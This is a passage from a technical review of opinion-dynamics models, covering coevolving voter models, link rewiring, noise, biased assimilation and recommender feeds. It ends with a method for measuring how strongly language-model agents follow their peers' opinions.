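If a neighbour acts first and adopts the dissenter's opinion, the number of active links grows. If the dissenter acts first and copies its neighbours, it returns to its previous opinion and 6 active links disappear. For q = 2, the formula counts a gain of 4 active links for every copy near the threshold, but seven times out of eight the next account to act is the dissenter, whose return cancels the gain. Active links therefore disappear at a much lower p than the formula predicts.

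Jędrzejewski, Toruniewska and colleagues (2020), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of active phase in coevolving nonlinear voter model*, show that the formula also assumes each account consults q different contacts, whereas the model lets an account consult the same contact more than once. Under the model's own rule, an account with a single disagreeing contact can therefore act even when q = 2. When active links are scarce, the pair approximation implies that nearly all acting accounts have just one disagreeing contact. Each copy then adds 6 active links, and the threshold becomes 6/7 for every q. So the formula's drop from 0.875 to 0.80 comes from assuming different contacts, and a more careful pair approximation would be even further from the simulated 0.47.

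Tracking larger groups of linked agents improves the calculation only somewhat. *Localized active phase in the coevolving voter model with fixed links* (Jang, San Miguel and Min, 2026) tracks groups of three as well as pairs. For the linear model with 8 contacts, its formula gives 0.77, compared with 0.857 from pairs alone and 0.68 in simulations. Demirel and colleagues found that some more elaborate approximations do worse than simple ones.

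A better method starts from the sorted state. Böhme and Gross (2010), in *Analytical calculation of fragmentation transitions in adaptive networks*, imagine two camps joined by a single active link and ask whether the number of active links then grows or shrinks on average. For the linear model in which every agent has k contacts, their equations reduce to

1 − p_c = [(1 + p_c)/2]^(k − 2)

With 8 contacts, this method gives 0.67, almost exactly the simulated value. With 4 contacts it gives 0.46, while the pair approximation gives 0.67, so the pair approximation is worse for sparse networks. The method covers only q = 1. For other values, a forecaster should simulate the model, which takes little computing for 1,000 agents, and use the pair approximation only as an upper limit on p_c.

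### Where the replacement contact comes from

The calculation so far assumes that a user who drops a contact always replaces them with a like-minded stranger. Min (2023), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Group Interactions*, points out that people often cannot tell what a stranger thinks, and reviews a version in which the replacement is a random agent. When opinions are evenly split, half of the replacements also disagree with the user, so each rewiring removes only half an active link on average. This changes the 1 in the denominator of the threshold formula to 1/2, which raises p_c from 0.875 to 0.93 for 8 contacts and q = 0.5.

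Jędrzejewski and colleagues found that random replacement also makes a fourth outcome possible, in which both opinions survive in one network with unequal shares and holders of the majority opinion have more contacts on average. In their pair approximation, this can happen for q between about 0.54 and 1 when agents have 8 contacts. At q = 0.8, the even split becomes unstable at p = 0.8. In their simulations of 10,000 agents with 6 contacts each, unequal coexistence appeared over a much narrower range of p than they had calculated. A forecaster who sees a stable 70–30 split therefore can't rule out a voter model, but should check whether people replace contacts without regard to opinion.

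When replacement contacts are chosen at random, two results for the linear model add to what a forecaster needs to know. According to *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs* (2015), the threshold depends on how opinions are initially divided. Starnini and colleagues report that when rewiring is rare, consensus time grows only as ln N if the chosen agent copies its contact, but exponentially if it passes its own opinion to the contact. On fixed networks, the direction of copying mattered mainly where some agents had many more contacts than others.

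An agent that drops a contact may find no suitable replacement. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Formation in a Spatially Constrained Coevolving Nonlinear Voter Model*, placed 4,096 agents on a map and let them link only to agents within a fixed distance. If an agent dropped a contact and no unlinked, like-minded agent was in range, the link disappeared. Every agent started out linked to everyone in range, so most early attempts to replace a contact failed and the network thinned out. Some agents lost all their contacts. Consensus occurred at fewer settings than in the unrestricted model, and in the linear model with p = 0.25 it weakened steadily as the population grew. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.1, where the unrestricted model predicts exponentially long-lived coexistence, every run froze, and the time to freeze hardly changed with population size. Coexistence forecasts for q below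 1 thus depend on a steady supply of new contacts.

Other links, such as those to family or coworkers, can't be dropped. Jang and colleagues make a share f of links permanent in the linear model, which reduces rewiring and raises the threshold to p_c/(1 − f). With their p_c of 0.77 for 8 contacts, the threshold reaches 1 when about 23% of links are permanent, and beyond that no amount of unfollowing fragments the network. The permanent links also form a large connected group once f exceeds 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of contacts, or one in seven for 8 contacts. If a fifth of the links in the running example were permanent, these links alone would connect about 620 of the 1,000 accounts. Heavy rewiring would then leave one large group and a smaller one, instead of the two halves the original model predicts. Jang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations of 4,000 agents with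 4 contacts each.

The results also depend on how agents choose between leaving and giving in. In *Fragmentation transitions*, p is the same for everyone. In *Fitting In and Breaking Up* (Kureh and Porter, 2019), an agent facing a disagreeing contact drops that contact with probability equal to the share of its contacts who agree with it, raised to the power q, and otherwise adopts the contact's opinion. With 5 agreeing contacts out of 8 and q = 2, an account has a 39% chance of leaving and a 61% chance of giving in. Whether agents replaced a dropped contact with a random agent, a like-minded agent or nobody made little difference, and the initial network mattered more. In some networks, an opinion that began in the minority spread to almost everyone, because its holders were in the majority among their own contacts. The sensitivity to the replacement rule is therefore specific to models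 with a fixed p, and data on whether isolated users give in more often than well-supported ones would show which kind of model applies.

### Occasional changes of mind

A fragmented network is frozen only if nobody changes opinion spontaneously. *Emergence of complex structures from nonlinear interactions and noise in coevolving networks* (Raducha and San Miguel, 2020) adds such changes. At the end of its turn, an agent has a probability ε of drawing a random opinion, which half the time is the one it already holds.

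Take two separate camps. When one member of camp A switches to B, it disagrees with all its contacts and soon acts. If it rewires, it links to a random holder of B, who is almost certainly in the other camp, and the two camps are connected again. Copying and rewiring then remove the connection until the next spontaneous switch. The camps keep separating and rejoining, and Raducha and San Miguel estimate the noise level at which the network spends half its time in two pieces:

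ε = (4/N)·(1/k)^(2q)·(2^q + 2)·p

In the running example with p = 0.9, the noise rate needed to keep the camps joined is about 0.0015 at q = 0.5, 0.0002 at q = 1 and 0.000005 at q = 2. That is one random draw somewhere in the population every four or five sweeps in the linear case (q = 1), and one in about 190 sweeps at q = 2. Less noise is needed when q is large because accounts rarely act on a single disagreement, so the connections between them last longer.

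Real users surely change their minds for outside reasons more often than that, and the threshold falls in proportion to 1/N, so complete and lasting separation is unlikely in a large population. A more plausible outcome is two like-minded communities with a few links between them, which would be polarisation but not fragmentation. Raducha and San Miguel also found this outcome, at higher noise. They compared the formula with simulations of 250 agents with 4 contacts on average, and it reproduced the trends with q and population size.

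With noise, a population in the linear model with low p switches back and forth between unanimity for A and unanimity for B, so neither opinion wins permanently. With q = 2, the population stays with the opinion it first settled on. This consensus persists in arbitrarily large populations, whereas the linear model's consensus disappears as N grows.

### Friends of friends and link recommendation

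Social platforms often suggest contacts of existing contacts. Raducha, Min and San Miguel (2018), in *Coevolving nonlinear voter model with triadic closure*, add a similar rule to the nonlinear voter model. An agent that drops a contact can link only to a like-minded agent two steps away, and it keeps the old contact if no such agent exists. They simulated networks of 1,000 and 5,000 agents with 8 contacts on average, running each setting 500 times.

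For q above 1, the outcomes were again consensus at low p and two camps at high p. For q below 1 and low p, coexistence gave way to a shattered network, in which about 60% of agents (some 600 accounts in the running example) had no contacts and the other 40% formed one connected group whose members kept changing opinion. Isolation is permanent under this rule because an account that everyone has dropped is no longer a friend of anybody's friend, so nobody can link to it again, and it has no contacts through which to find new ones. The time before the remaining group stops changing still grows exponentially with N.

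Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, directly model recommendations such as those on Facebook and LinkedIn as friend-of-a-friend rewiring. They compare this with global rewiring, which lets an agent link to any like-minded agent. Each population has 100 agents, split evenly between two opinions. They ran each setting 500 times on three types of network: random networks, small-world networks (in which most contacts know one another) and networks with a few highly connected hubs. On each turn, an agent moves one of its links with probability p and copies a random contact's opinion with probability 1 − p.

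With global rewiring and high p, the network split into two groups of nearly equal size, as in the older models. Friend-of-a-friend rewiring produced many small groups and many isolated agents. The most common group size was about 8 of the 100 agents in small-world networks, about 18 in random networks and about 37 in hub-based networks.

Friend-of-a-friend rewiring also makes the transition smoother. Under global rewiring, the largest group shrinks suddenly near the threshold, where runs also take longest to reach a final state. Under friend-of-a-friend rewiring, the largest group shrinks gradually from low p onwards, and runs finish sooner at the settings where global rewiring is slowest. A platform that relies on friend-of-a-friend suggestions might therefore fragment gradually, without the slowdown that would otherwise warn of a threshold.

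Friend-of-a-friend rewiring also left final opinions more evenly balanced, so fewer runs ended near unanimity, and the networks were more polarised by Veider and colleagues' definition. In their concluding section, they write that local rewiring raises magnetisation (the opinion balance m) and slows the approach to a final state, but their results show the opposite on both points.

Several features of the model limit what it can predict for a real platform. It is linear, and its main results come from networks with only 4 contacts per agent. Networks with more contacts split into fewer separate groups. Runs with 200 and 400 agents gave qualitatively similar results, but these populations are still small. Agents also replace contacts who agree with them, so every agent has more chances to lose its last contact than in Min and San Miguel's model, where people drop only those they disagree with.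 Raducha and colleagues, who used 8 contacts and allowed only disagreeing links to move, found large-scale isolation only for q below 1.

Veider and colleagues did not fit their model to data or include the platform's influence on which posts people see. Researchers could check whether the result carries over to a given platform by measuring how many contacts users have, how often they drop people they agree with, and what share of new links comes from suggestions.

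## Adding biased users and personalised feeds

Opinions can also harden when no links are rewired, because users discount what they disagree with or because the feed selects posts based on each user's past behaviour. Psychologists call the first cause biased assimilation, which means giving more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. Lord, Ross and Lepper demonstrated it in 1979 with people whose opposing views became more extreme after they saw the same inconclusive evidence.

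### Averaging with a bias exponent

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turn this finding into an equation. An opinion in their model is a number x from 0 to 1, the person's degree of support for option A. They start from a rule that DeGroot proposed in 1974, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. They then multiply the contacts' support for A by x^b and their support for B by (1 − x)^b, where b is the strength of the bias. For a person with k contacts whose opinions add up to S, and who gives their own opinion weight w,

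new x = [w·x + x^b·S] / [w + x^b·S + (1 − x)^b·(k − S)]

Suppose an account has x = 0.7 and w = 1, and its 8 contacts are evenly balanced, so S = 4. With b = 2, the numerator is 0.7 + 0.49 × 4 = 2.66 and the denominator is 1 + 1.96 + 0.36 = 3.32, so the new opinion is 0.80. With b = 1 the account stays at 0.70, and with b = 0, which is DeGroot's plain average, it moves to 0.52. Balanced contacts therefore make a strongly biased account more extreme, although they moderate an unbiased one. If b = 2 and the contacts' opinions never change, the tipping point is 1 − y, where y is their average support for A. An account that starts above 0.6 therefore moves all the way to A even if its contacts lean 60–40 towards B.

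Dandekar and colleagues call a process polarising if it increases disagreement, measured as the sum of squared differences in opinion across all links. They prove that plain averaging never increases this sum, however strongly people prefer contacts who agree with them (homophily). Averaging cannot take anyone outside the range of opinions they hear, so like-minded contacts only slow the approach to agreement. Suppose two equal groups start on opposite sides of the middle and everyone has a share c of their contacts in the other group. If people give their own opinion no weight, each round multiplies the gap between the groups by 1 − 2c. With 1 cross-group contact in 8, the gap shrinks by a quarter per round.

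With bias, the multiplier for a small gap becomes b + 1 − 2c, so the gap grows whenever b exceeds 2c. This is the threshold in their main theorem, which they write as 2/(h + 1), where h is the ratio of same-group to other-group contacts in groups of equal size. Below the threshold, everyone ends up at 0.5. Between the threshold and b = 1, the groups settle a fixed distance apart. When b is 1 or more, the groups move to 0 and 1, however little homophily there is.

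With 2 of 8 contacts in the other group, the threshold is b = 0.5. At b = 0.6 the groups settle at 0.88 and 0.12, and at b = 0.75 they settle at 0.99 and 0.01. A forecaster who estimates b at 0.4 to 0.8 can't rule out either full agreement or almost complete division. The theorem covers two identical groups with the same bias throughout, and real groups are rarely so symmetrical.

### Three recommenders

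Dandekar and colleagues also ask whether recommendation algorithms polarise their users. In their model, users own red and blue books, which stand for the two sides of an issue, and can acquire only books the algorithm recommends. An unbiased user is equally likely to accept a recommended book of either colour. A biased user accepts a recommended red book with probability equal to the red share of their shelf, which corresponds to b = 1. The algorithm polarises a user whose shelf is 60% red if the next book they accept has more than a 60% chance of being red.

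SimpleSALSA picks a random book from the user's shelf, then a random owner of that book, then a random book from that owner's shelf. SimpleICF picks a random book from the user's shelf and recommends the book whose owners overlap most with the first book's owners. SimplePPR repeats SimpleSALSA's walk many times and recommends the book it reaches most often. The table applies the three algorithms' formulas to a user with a 60% red shelf, assuming a very large catalogue and tastes spread evenly from all blue to all red.

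| Algorithm | Next accepted book is red, unbiased user | Next accepted book is red, biased user |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 53% | 63% |
| SimpleICF | 60% | 69% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

SimplePPR polarises even unbiased users because it always recommends the top-scoring book, and a slight lean is enough to make that book red. The other two algorithms make some random choices, so they preserve or dilute the user's lean and can polarise only biased users. The result covers only the next purchase. Someone assessing a real feed could check whether the software always shows the highest-ranked post or samples among good candidates.

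### Reluctance to switch in a voter model

An account in a two-opinion model supports A completely or not at all. Under the rule above, an account with any bias would give the other side zero weight and never switch. A voter model therefore needs a milder version of the rule, in which a biased account is less likely to switch than its share of disagreeing contacts implies. The effect on consensus time depends on whether the account is reluctant to leave its current opinion or one it habitually prefers.

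If every account in the linear model becomes half as likely to leave its current opinion, whichever opinion that is, consensus takes twice as long. The average time for 1,000 fully connected accounts rises from 693 to 1,386 sweeps, and each side keeps the same chance of winning. Unequal reluctance slows consensus more. *Heterogeneous Voter Models* (Masuda, Gibert and Redner, 2010) gives each agent its own switching rate r and shows that consensus time is multiplied by the average of 1/r. If half the accounts switch at the normal rate and half at a tenth of it, the multiplier is 5.5 and consensus takes about 3,800 sweeps. An account's influence on which opinion wins is also proportional to 1/r, so 100 accounts that switch at a tenth of the normal rate and all hold A win 53% of the time against 900 ordinary holders of B.

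Reluctance to switch has the opposite effect when it grows the longer an account holds its opinion. *Slower is faster* (2009) showed that such inertia can speed up consensus, and *Ordering dynamics in the voter model with aging* (2019) reports the same for a voter model with memory. Accounts in the majority meet disagreement less often, so they have usually held their opinion longer and are harder to convert, which gives the majority an advantage that the linear model lacks. *Aging in some opinion formation models* (2023) finds that consensus is easiest when reluctance builds up at an intermediate rate. *Complete aging in the noisy voter model enhances consensus formation* (Llabrés, Oliver-Bonafoux and colleagues, 2024) finds that consensus survives more spontaneous opinion changes if those changes also become rarer the longer an account holds its opinion.

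Fixed preferences can prevent consensus for any practical period. In the partisan voter model, which Masuda and colleagues introduced, each agent permanently prefers one of two options. An agent that meets a disagreeing contact adopts the contact's opinion with probability (1 + d)/2 if it prefers that opinion and (1 − d)/2 if it doesn't, where d is the strength of the preference. When half the agents prefer each option, the population drifts towards a mixed state in which a share (1 + d)/2 of agents hold the opinion they prefer, and it reaches consensus only through a rare run of chance events.

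Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral (2023), in *Partisan Voter Model*, show that the time to consensus then grows roughly as exp[N·d²/(2(1 − d²))]. Solving their full equation for 1,000 agents gives a consensus time 1.5 times that of the same model without preferences at d = 0.05, 11 times at d = 0.1 and about 8 million times at d = 0.2. Yet even at d = 0.2 only 60% of agents hold their preferred opinion, so a single survey would barely reveal the preferences that keep the population mixed. If more than a share (1 + d)/2 of agents prefer A, however, the population reaches consensus on A in a time that grows only as ln N. At d = 0.05, 526 of 1,000 agents are enough. *Partisan voter model on complex networks* (2026) finds that fixed preferences also produce coexistence on networks with limited contacts.

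### A feed built from each account's past

A feed can create lasting preferences in accounts that started without any. De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2022), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, add a personal source of information to each agent in the linear model. On its turn, an agent follows this source with probability λ, the strength of personalisation, and otherwise copies a random agent. The source suggests A or B according to a running tally n of the agent's past, which rises by 1 after every turn the agent ends holding A and falls by 1 after every turn it ends holding B:

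chance that the source suggests A = g^n / (1 + g^n)

The parameter g > 1 sets how fast the source adapts. An account that ended 7 of its first 10 turns with A has n = 4, and with g = 1.5 its source suggests A 84% of the time. If the account now holds A, 3 of its 8 contacts disagree and λ = 0.3, it switches with probability 0.7 × 3/8 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 0.31, instead of 0.38 without the source. The software thus produces biased assimilation towards the account's habitual opinion.

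Whether the population agrees depends on whether one side's overall lead is large enough to overcome habits favouring the other side. When g is large, the source almost always suggests the side that is ahead in an account's tally. If the opinion balance is m, the tally of an account with an A habit changes on average by (1 − λ)m + λ per turn, and that of an account with a B habit by (1 − λ)m − λ. The B habit dies out only if m is greater than λ/(1 − λ). Otherwise both habits reinforce themselves indefinitely.

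Habits take about 1/λ² sweeps to form, because the pull of the source separates the tallies in proportion to time while chance spreads them only as its square root. That waiting time does not depend on the size of the population, but the lead that one side builds up meanwhile does. In simulations, De Marzo and colleagues found that the lead is at most about t/√N after t sweeps. Setting the lead at t = 1/λ² equal to λ/(1 − λ) gives the largest population that can still agree:

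N_c = (1 − λ)² / λ⁶ for λ below 0.5, and 1/λ⁴ above that

For any fixed λ above zero, a large enough population develops lasting habits before either side gains the lead needed to overturn them.

| Strength λ | Habits form after | Critical size N_c | Forecast for 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 sweeps | 810,000 | Consensus |
| 0.2 | 25 sweeps | 10,000 | Consensus |
| 0.28 | 13 sweeps | about 1,080 | Either |
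| 0.35 | 8 sweeps | about 230 | Lasting split |
| 0.5 | 4 sweeps | 16 | Lasting split |

For the running example, the threshold is λ = 0.28. In De Marzo and colleagues' simulations with different population sizes, the share of runs that reached consensus fell gradually around N_c, so the threshold is not sharp. The calculation also assumes that everyone can meet everyone, and they leave other networks to future work. Because each account in the example has only 8 contacts, 0.28 is only a rough guide.

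Below the threshold, personalisation speeds up agreement. At λ = 0.1, the 1,000 accounts usually reach consensus soon after habits form at about 100 sweeps, because every source then favours the side that is ahead. Without personalisation, they need 693 sweeps on average. With a million accounts, the same λ produces a lasting split, so a small pilot can give the opposite result from the full launch.

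A slowly adapting source delays the outcome more than it changes it. With g = 1.01, habits take roughly 1,000 sweeps to form at λ = 0.33, and the threshold for 1,000 accounts rises from 0.28 to at least about 0.33.

De Marzo and colleagues call the lasting split polarised, but by the definition used so far it is coexistence, because every account still meets every other and links do not join like-minded accounts. Accounts also keep changing their minds. At λ = 0.3 and an even split, an account with an A habit holds A after only 65% of its turns. One prediction is that a lasting split can't be more lopsided than m = λ/(1 − λ), which can be tested without measuring g. At λ = 0.28, neither side can hold more than about 69% of accounts for long, unless it takes over completely.

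### What the split depends on

The split depends on the tally keeping an account's whole history, so that its first weeks on the platform count as much as its latest ones. If the source instead stores only the current opinion and always suggests it, an account repeats its own opinion with probability λ and copies someone else the rest of the time. This is the linear model slowed by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.28, 1,000 accounts take 963 sweeps to agree, and populations of any size eventually agree. In models where reluctance to switch grows with time since the last switch, memory also resets at every switch, and consensus becomes easier. The forecast therefore depends on how far back a platform's ranking data goes.

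The source also has no rule for showing accounts the opposite opinion. If a fifth of its suggestions were random, an account with an A habit at λ = 0.3 would hold A after 62% of its turns instead of 65%. The habits would weaken but still reinforce themselves, so random suggestions alone would not end the split in a large population.

Shared news, which the model leaves out, has more effect. Suppose a share s of all turns, taken from those spent copying others, goes to a common source that always favours A. If A and B habits start in equal numbers, the balance moves to m = s/(λ + s). The average change in a B-habit account's tally turns positive once s is greater than λ²/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.3, this takes 13% of turns, less than half the share that goes to the personal source. News that favours each side equally often would not do this. If λ is 0.5 or more, no amount of shared news is enough,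 because the two shares cannot add up to more than 1.

Extensions to more than two opinions exist, for example in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (2022).

### Feeds that hide disagreeing contacts

Some feeds influence opinion by leaving posts out. In *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure* (Peralta, Neri and colleagues, 2021), the feed hides each disagreeing contact with probability f, and the account responds to the contacts it can still see. Unlike link recommendation, this leaves the links unchanged. If 3 of 8 contacts disagree and f = 0.5, the chance of switching in the linear model falls from 0.38 to 0.22. If 7 disagree, it falls from 0.88 to 0.75.

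The power rule gives the same chances with q at about 1.6 and 2.1. A feed that hides disagreement therefore makes linear users look like users who respond to majorities. A value of q fitted to behaviour on a platform describes the users and the feed together, so it may stop being valid when the platform changes its ranking.

Hiding posts helps the larger side, as q above 1 does. In the mean-field equation of Peralta and colleagues for the linear model, a small lead grows at the rate f(1 − f)/[2(1 − f/2)²] per sweep, which is 0.22 at f = 0.5. A fully connected population of 1,000 would then leave an even split in about 16 sweeps and reach consensus in about 14 more, for a total of 30, compared with 693 without hidden posts. The rate peaks at f = 2/3, where they also find that consensus withstands the most spontaneous changes of opinion.

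Communities can reverse the outcome, as they do for q = 2, and two groups that mostly talk among themselves may settle on opposite opinions. If one contact in eight is in the other group and accounts have many contacts, the equations give a stable split once f is above about 0.69. At f = 0.8, about 91% of each group holds the local opinion. Peralta and colleagues simulated the linear model with f = 0.8 and a little noise on a network of 973 American political blogs from 2004, and the two camps settled close to the predicted shares of about 91% and 92%. The links were real but the opinion changes were simulated, so the test shows that the equations work on an irregular network but provides little evidence about how bloggers change their opinions.

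Sparse networks split less easily. The split disappeared when each account had about 5 contacts in its own group and 1 in the other, so the running example, with only 8 contacts, may need f well above 0.69 to split, or may not split at all. The switching rule also matters. When accounts follow the majority of their contacts and sometimes change their minds at random, hiding promotes coexistence because it removes some of the contacts whose combined pressure would otherwise produce agreement.

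A platform may also hide one side's posts more than the other's. Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez (2021), in *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias*, find that a strong enough imbalance can decide the final opinion. Under their equations, if the feed hides A's posts from holders of B with probability 0.6 and B's posts from holders of A with probability 0.4, a fully connected, evenly split population of 1,000 linear accounts initially shifts towards B by about 45 accounts per sweep. Chance alone would shift about 22 per sweep, in either direction. They also find that the time to settle varies widely with the settings and starting point, so it is harder to forecast when the population will settle than which opinion will prevail.

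### Feeds that react to engagement

Commercial feeds infer opinions from clicks, likes and viewing time, and what they then show affects what users click next. In an early model of this loop by Rossi and colleagues (2021), a single user receives one of two articles at the extremes of a topic. According to the summary in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025), recommendations made the user's opinion more extreme, and extreme opinions produced more clicks.

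*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) extends the loop to a population and allows articles with any position. Each user's next opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion, their current opinion and the latest recommendation. The system repeats whichever recommendation has earned the best response so far and tries a random new one at fixed intervals. In the simplest case it never tries a new one, and each user's opinion settles at a fixed weighted average of their starting opinion and the first article they received.

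Suppose starting opinions and articles follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If users give no lasting weight to their starting opinion, each ends up at the position of a randomly chosen article. The distribution of opinions is unchanged, but users have moved a root-mean-square distance of 1.4σ. If the starting opinion keeps a third of the weight, the standard deviation of opinions falls by a quarter and users still move by 0.94σ on the same measure. In simulations with regular experimentation, Lanzetti and colleagues again found that individuals moved most in the settings where the distribution changed least. This contrast between individual and overall change faded as users gave more weight to their starting opinions.

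A forecaster who finds a 500–500 split in two surveys can't tell whether the feed has had any effect. Detecting an effect requires following the same accounts over time, preferably alongside a comparison group with a different feed, because people also change their minds without feeds. The total stays stable in this model because it assumes that articles are distributed like the starting opinions and that users do not influence one another. If the supply of articles leaned one way, the whole distribution would shift.

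Davidson and Ye vary how many positions the available videos take. Their 500 simulated users watch, like or dislike recommended videos over 1,000 rounds, and the feed weighs each user's past reactions against overall popularity. When videos took only the two extreme positions, users' opinions became strongly polarised and engagement was very high. With 3 to 9 evenly spaced positions, one video, often a neutral one, tended to go viral and pulled opinions together. With 11 or more, users mostly received videos close to their existing opinions, which changed little.

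Popularity serves here as the shared news missing from the model of De Marzo and colleagues. Opinions became more polarised when the feed gave popularity less than half the weight, especially in populations that began with moderate views, and less polarised when it gave popularity more than half. This result depends on viral content being moderate. The model's software identifies a single favourite across the whole population, so two camps can't each have their own viral video, a limitation Davidson and Ye acknowledge.

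The platform's goal matters as well as its content. In simulations in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a feed with no variety drove opinions to the extremes. Adding some variety narrowed the gap between groups but created a trade-off between engagement and polarisation. These simulations assume that people engage only with what they agree with, although the article notes that offensive or enraging posts can attract engagement too. If they do, a feed that maximises engagement may show users many posts they disagree with, and a model in which the feed only reinforces users' opinions would be inaccurate.

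*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) writes the platform's goal as a formula that rewards agreement between posts and users and penalises polarisation, among other things. In this model, the balance between these terms determines whether the best policy is well defined or can produce pathological opinion dynamics. Outsiders rarely know how a platform weights these terms, but they can estimate how often users follow the feed instead of their contacts, most directly through field experiments that change the feed for some users.

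## Measuring how strongly a language model follows its peers

Researchers can measure a language model's response function directly by sending it several hundred copies of a prompt that lists its peers' opinions, so a forecast for a population of language-model agents doesn't have to assume the power rule. Measuring how people respond to a feed takes field experiments, because researchers can't put the same person in the same situation a hundred times.

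### One prompt, many answers

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) used this approach in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* to test whether groups of agents can agree on a choice that has no right answer. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. In the April 2025 preprint, N agents all run the same model, and each holds one of two opinions. On its turn, an agent receives a list of all the other agents' random names and current opinions, and is asked to reply with the opinion it wants to support. The prompt leaves out the agent's own opinion, and agents keep no memory of earlier turns. The opinions are the letters k and z, because models have only a slight preference between them.

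A forecaster can adapt the procedure to any population of agents:

1. Take the prompt that the real agents will receive and decide how many peers it should list.
2. Write lists with many different majorities, from unanimity on one side to unanimity on the other, with names and order at random.
3. Send each kind of list many times and record the share of answers for each opinion. De Marzo and colleagues used 200 simulations for each curve in their robustness checks.
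4. Swap the two labels in half of the prompts, so that a liking for one word doesn't pass for a response to peers.
5. Fit a curve to the shares.
6. Repeat with shorter and longer lists.

### The majority force and its three regimes

For ten models in groups of 50, De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance of an agent choosing opinion A roughly follows

P(m) = [tanh(βm) + 1] / 2

Here m is the opinion balance, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force β sets how steeply the curve rises. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either opinion. If peers split 60–40 for A, so that m = 0.2, the chance of choosing A is 60% at β = 1, 69% at β = 2 and 77% at β = 3. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit this curve, because it tended to go against small majorities.

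β is easy to estimate with logistic regression, because the log-odds of A against B are 2βm, a straight line in m with slope 2β. If β is near 1, 500 answers to lists that split 75–25, half with A in the majority and half with B, give a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to tell a β of 2 from a β of 1, but not a β of 1.05 from a β of 0.95.

An updated agent ends up with A with probability P(m), whatever it held before. The opinions of updated agents therefore average 2P(m) − 1, which is tanh(βm), and they replace opinions that averaged m. With t in sweeps, this gives

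dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

For small m, the right-hand side is close to (β − 1)m, so a small lead shrinks if β is below 1 and, if β is above 1, grows until m = tanh(βm).

That value is always less than 1, because an agent whose peers all hold A still answers B with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). About N·e^(−2β) agents therefore dissent at any moment. This number falls to one when β = ln(N)/2, which is 3.45 for 1,000 agents. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by finding when ordinary fluctuations are large enough to make the group unanimous.

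| β | Regime | 1,000 agents who start evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No coordination (β below 1) | Stay near 500–500, usually within about 22 |
| 1.2 | Partial coordination (β between 1 and ln(N)/2) | Settle near 829–171 |
| 2 | Partial coordination | Settle near 979–21 |
| 4 | Coordination (β above ln(N)/2) | Reach unanimity in about 8 sweeps |

At β = 2 with 1,000 agents, the rough formula gives 18 dissenters and the full equation gives 21, because existing dissenters make further dissent a little more likely. All the dissenters can rejoin the majority at once, but by the same equations this would take roughly 20 million sweeps, and the wait grows exponentially with N. In the coordination regime, the time to full agreement grows only as ln N. Even there, agreement isn't perfectly stable, and at β = 4 one of the 1,000 agents defects about every three sweeps and usually returns at its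 next turn.

Simulated groups behaved much as expected from the regimes. For 50 agents the upper threshold is 1.96. De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 10 sweeps for each of five models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity every time, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards unanimity but did not reach it within 10 sweeps.

### How β relates to q

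Under the power rule, an agent holding B switches to A with probability ((1 + m)/2)^q, and an agent holding A switches to B with probability ((1 − m)/2)^q. The ratio of these probabilities is [(1 + m)/(1 − m)]^q, which is close to e^(2qm) when m is small. Under the tanh rule, the ratio is e^(2βm). Near an even split, β therefore corresponds to q, and in both models a small lead grows when the parameter is above 1.

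The rules differ in speed, because when opinions are evenly split, an agent switches with probability 1/2 under the tanh rule and 1/4 under the power rule with q = 2. A small lead for one opinion doubles about every 0.7 sweeps under the tanh rule with β = 2 and about every 1.4 sweeps under the power rule.

They differ much more near consensus, as the odds of moving towards the majority rather than away from it show.

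| Split among peers | Odds at q = 2 | Odds at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 75–25 | 9 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 90–10 | 81 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 100–0 | No defections | 55 to 1 |

Once all agents in a voter model agree, they stay in agreement, but under the tanh rule some can dissent again. A voter model with q = 2, fitted to answers near an even split, predicts that 1,000 fully connected agents become unanimous in about 14 sweeps. The tanh rule fits the same answers almost as well but predicts that about 21 agents still dissent after 14 million sweeps.

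For the same reason, β = 1 differs from the linear voter model (q = 1). In that model, chance alone brings 1,000 agents to consensus after 693 sweeps on average. With β = 1, an agent facing a unanimous list goes against it 12% of the time, and the group does not reach consensus in any practical length of time.

A more general conversion works for any measured curve. Let f(x) be the chance of switching when a share x of peers disagree. Near an even split, the curve behaves like a power rule with

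q = f′(1/2) / [2·f(1/2)]

where f′ is the slope, and a small lead grows at the rate 2·f(1/2)·(q − 1) per sweep. Suppose a model switches 5% of the time when 40% of its peers disagree, 10% at 50%, and 25% at 60%. The slope is about 1, so q is about 5 and the growth rate is 0.8 per sweep. The height of the curve matters as well as its steepness. A model that almost never switches at an even split stays there for a long time even if its q is high.

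### Does a larger group agree less?

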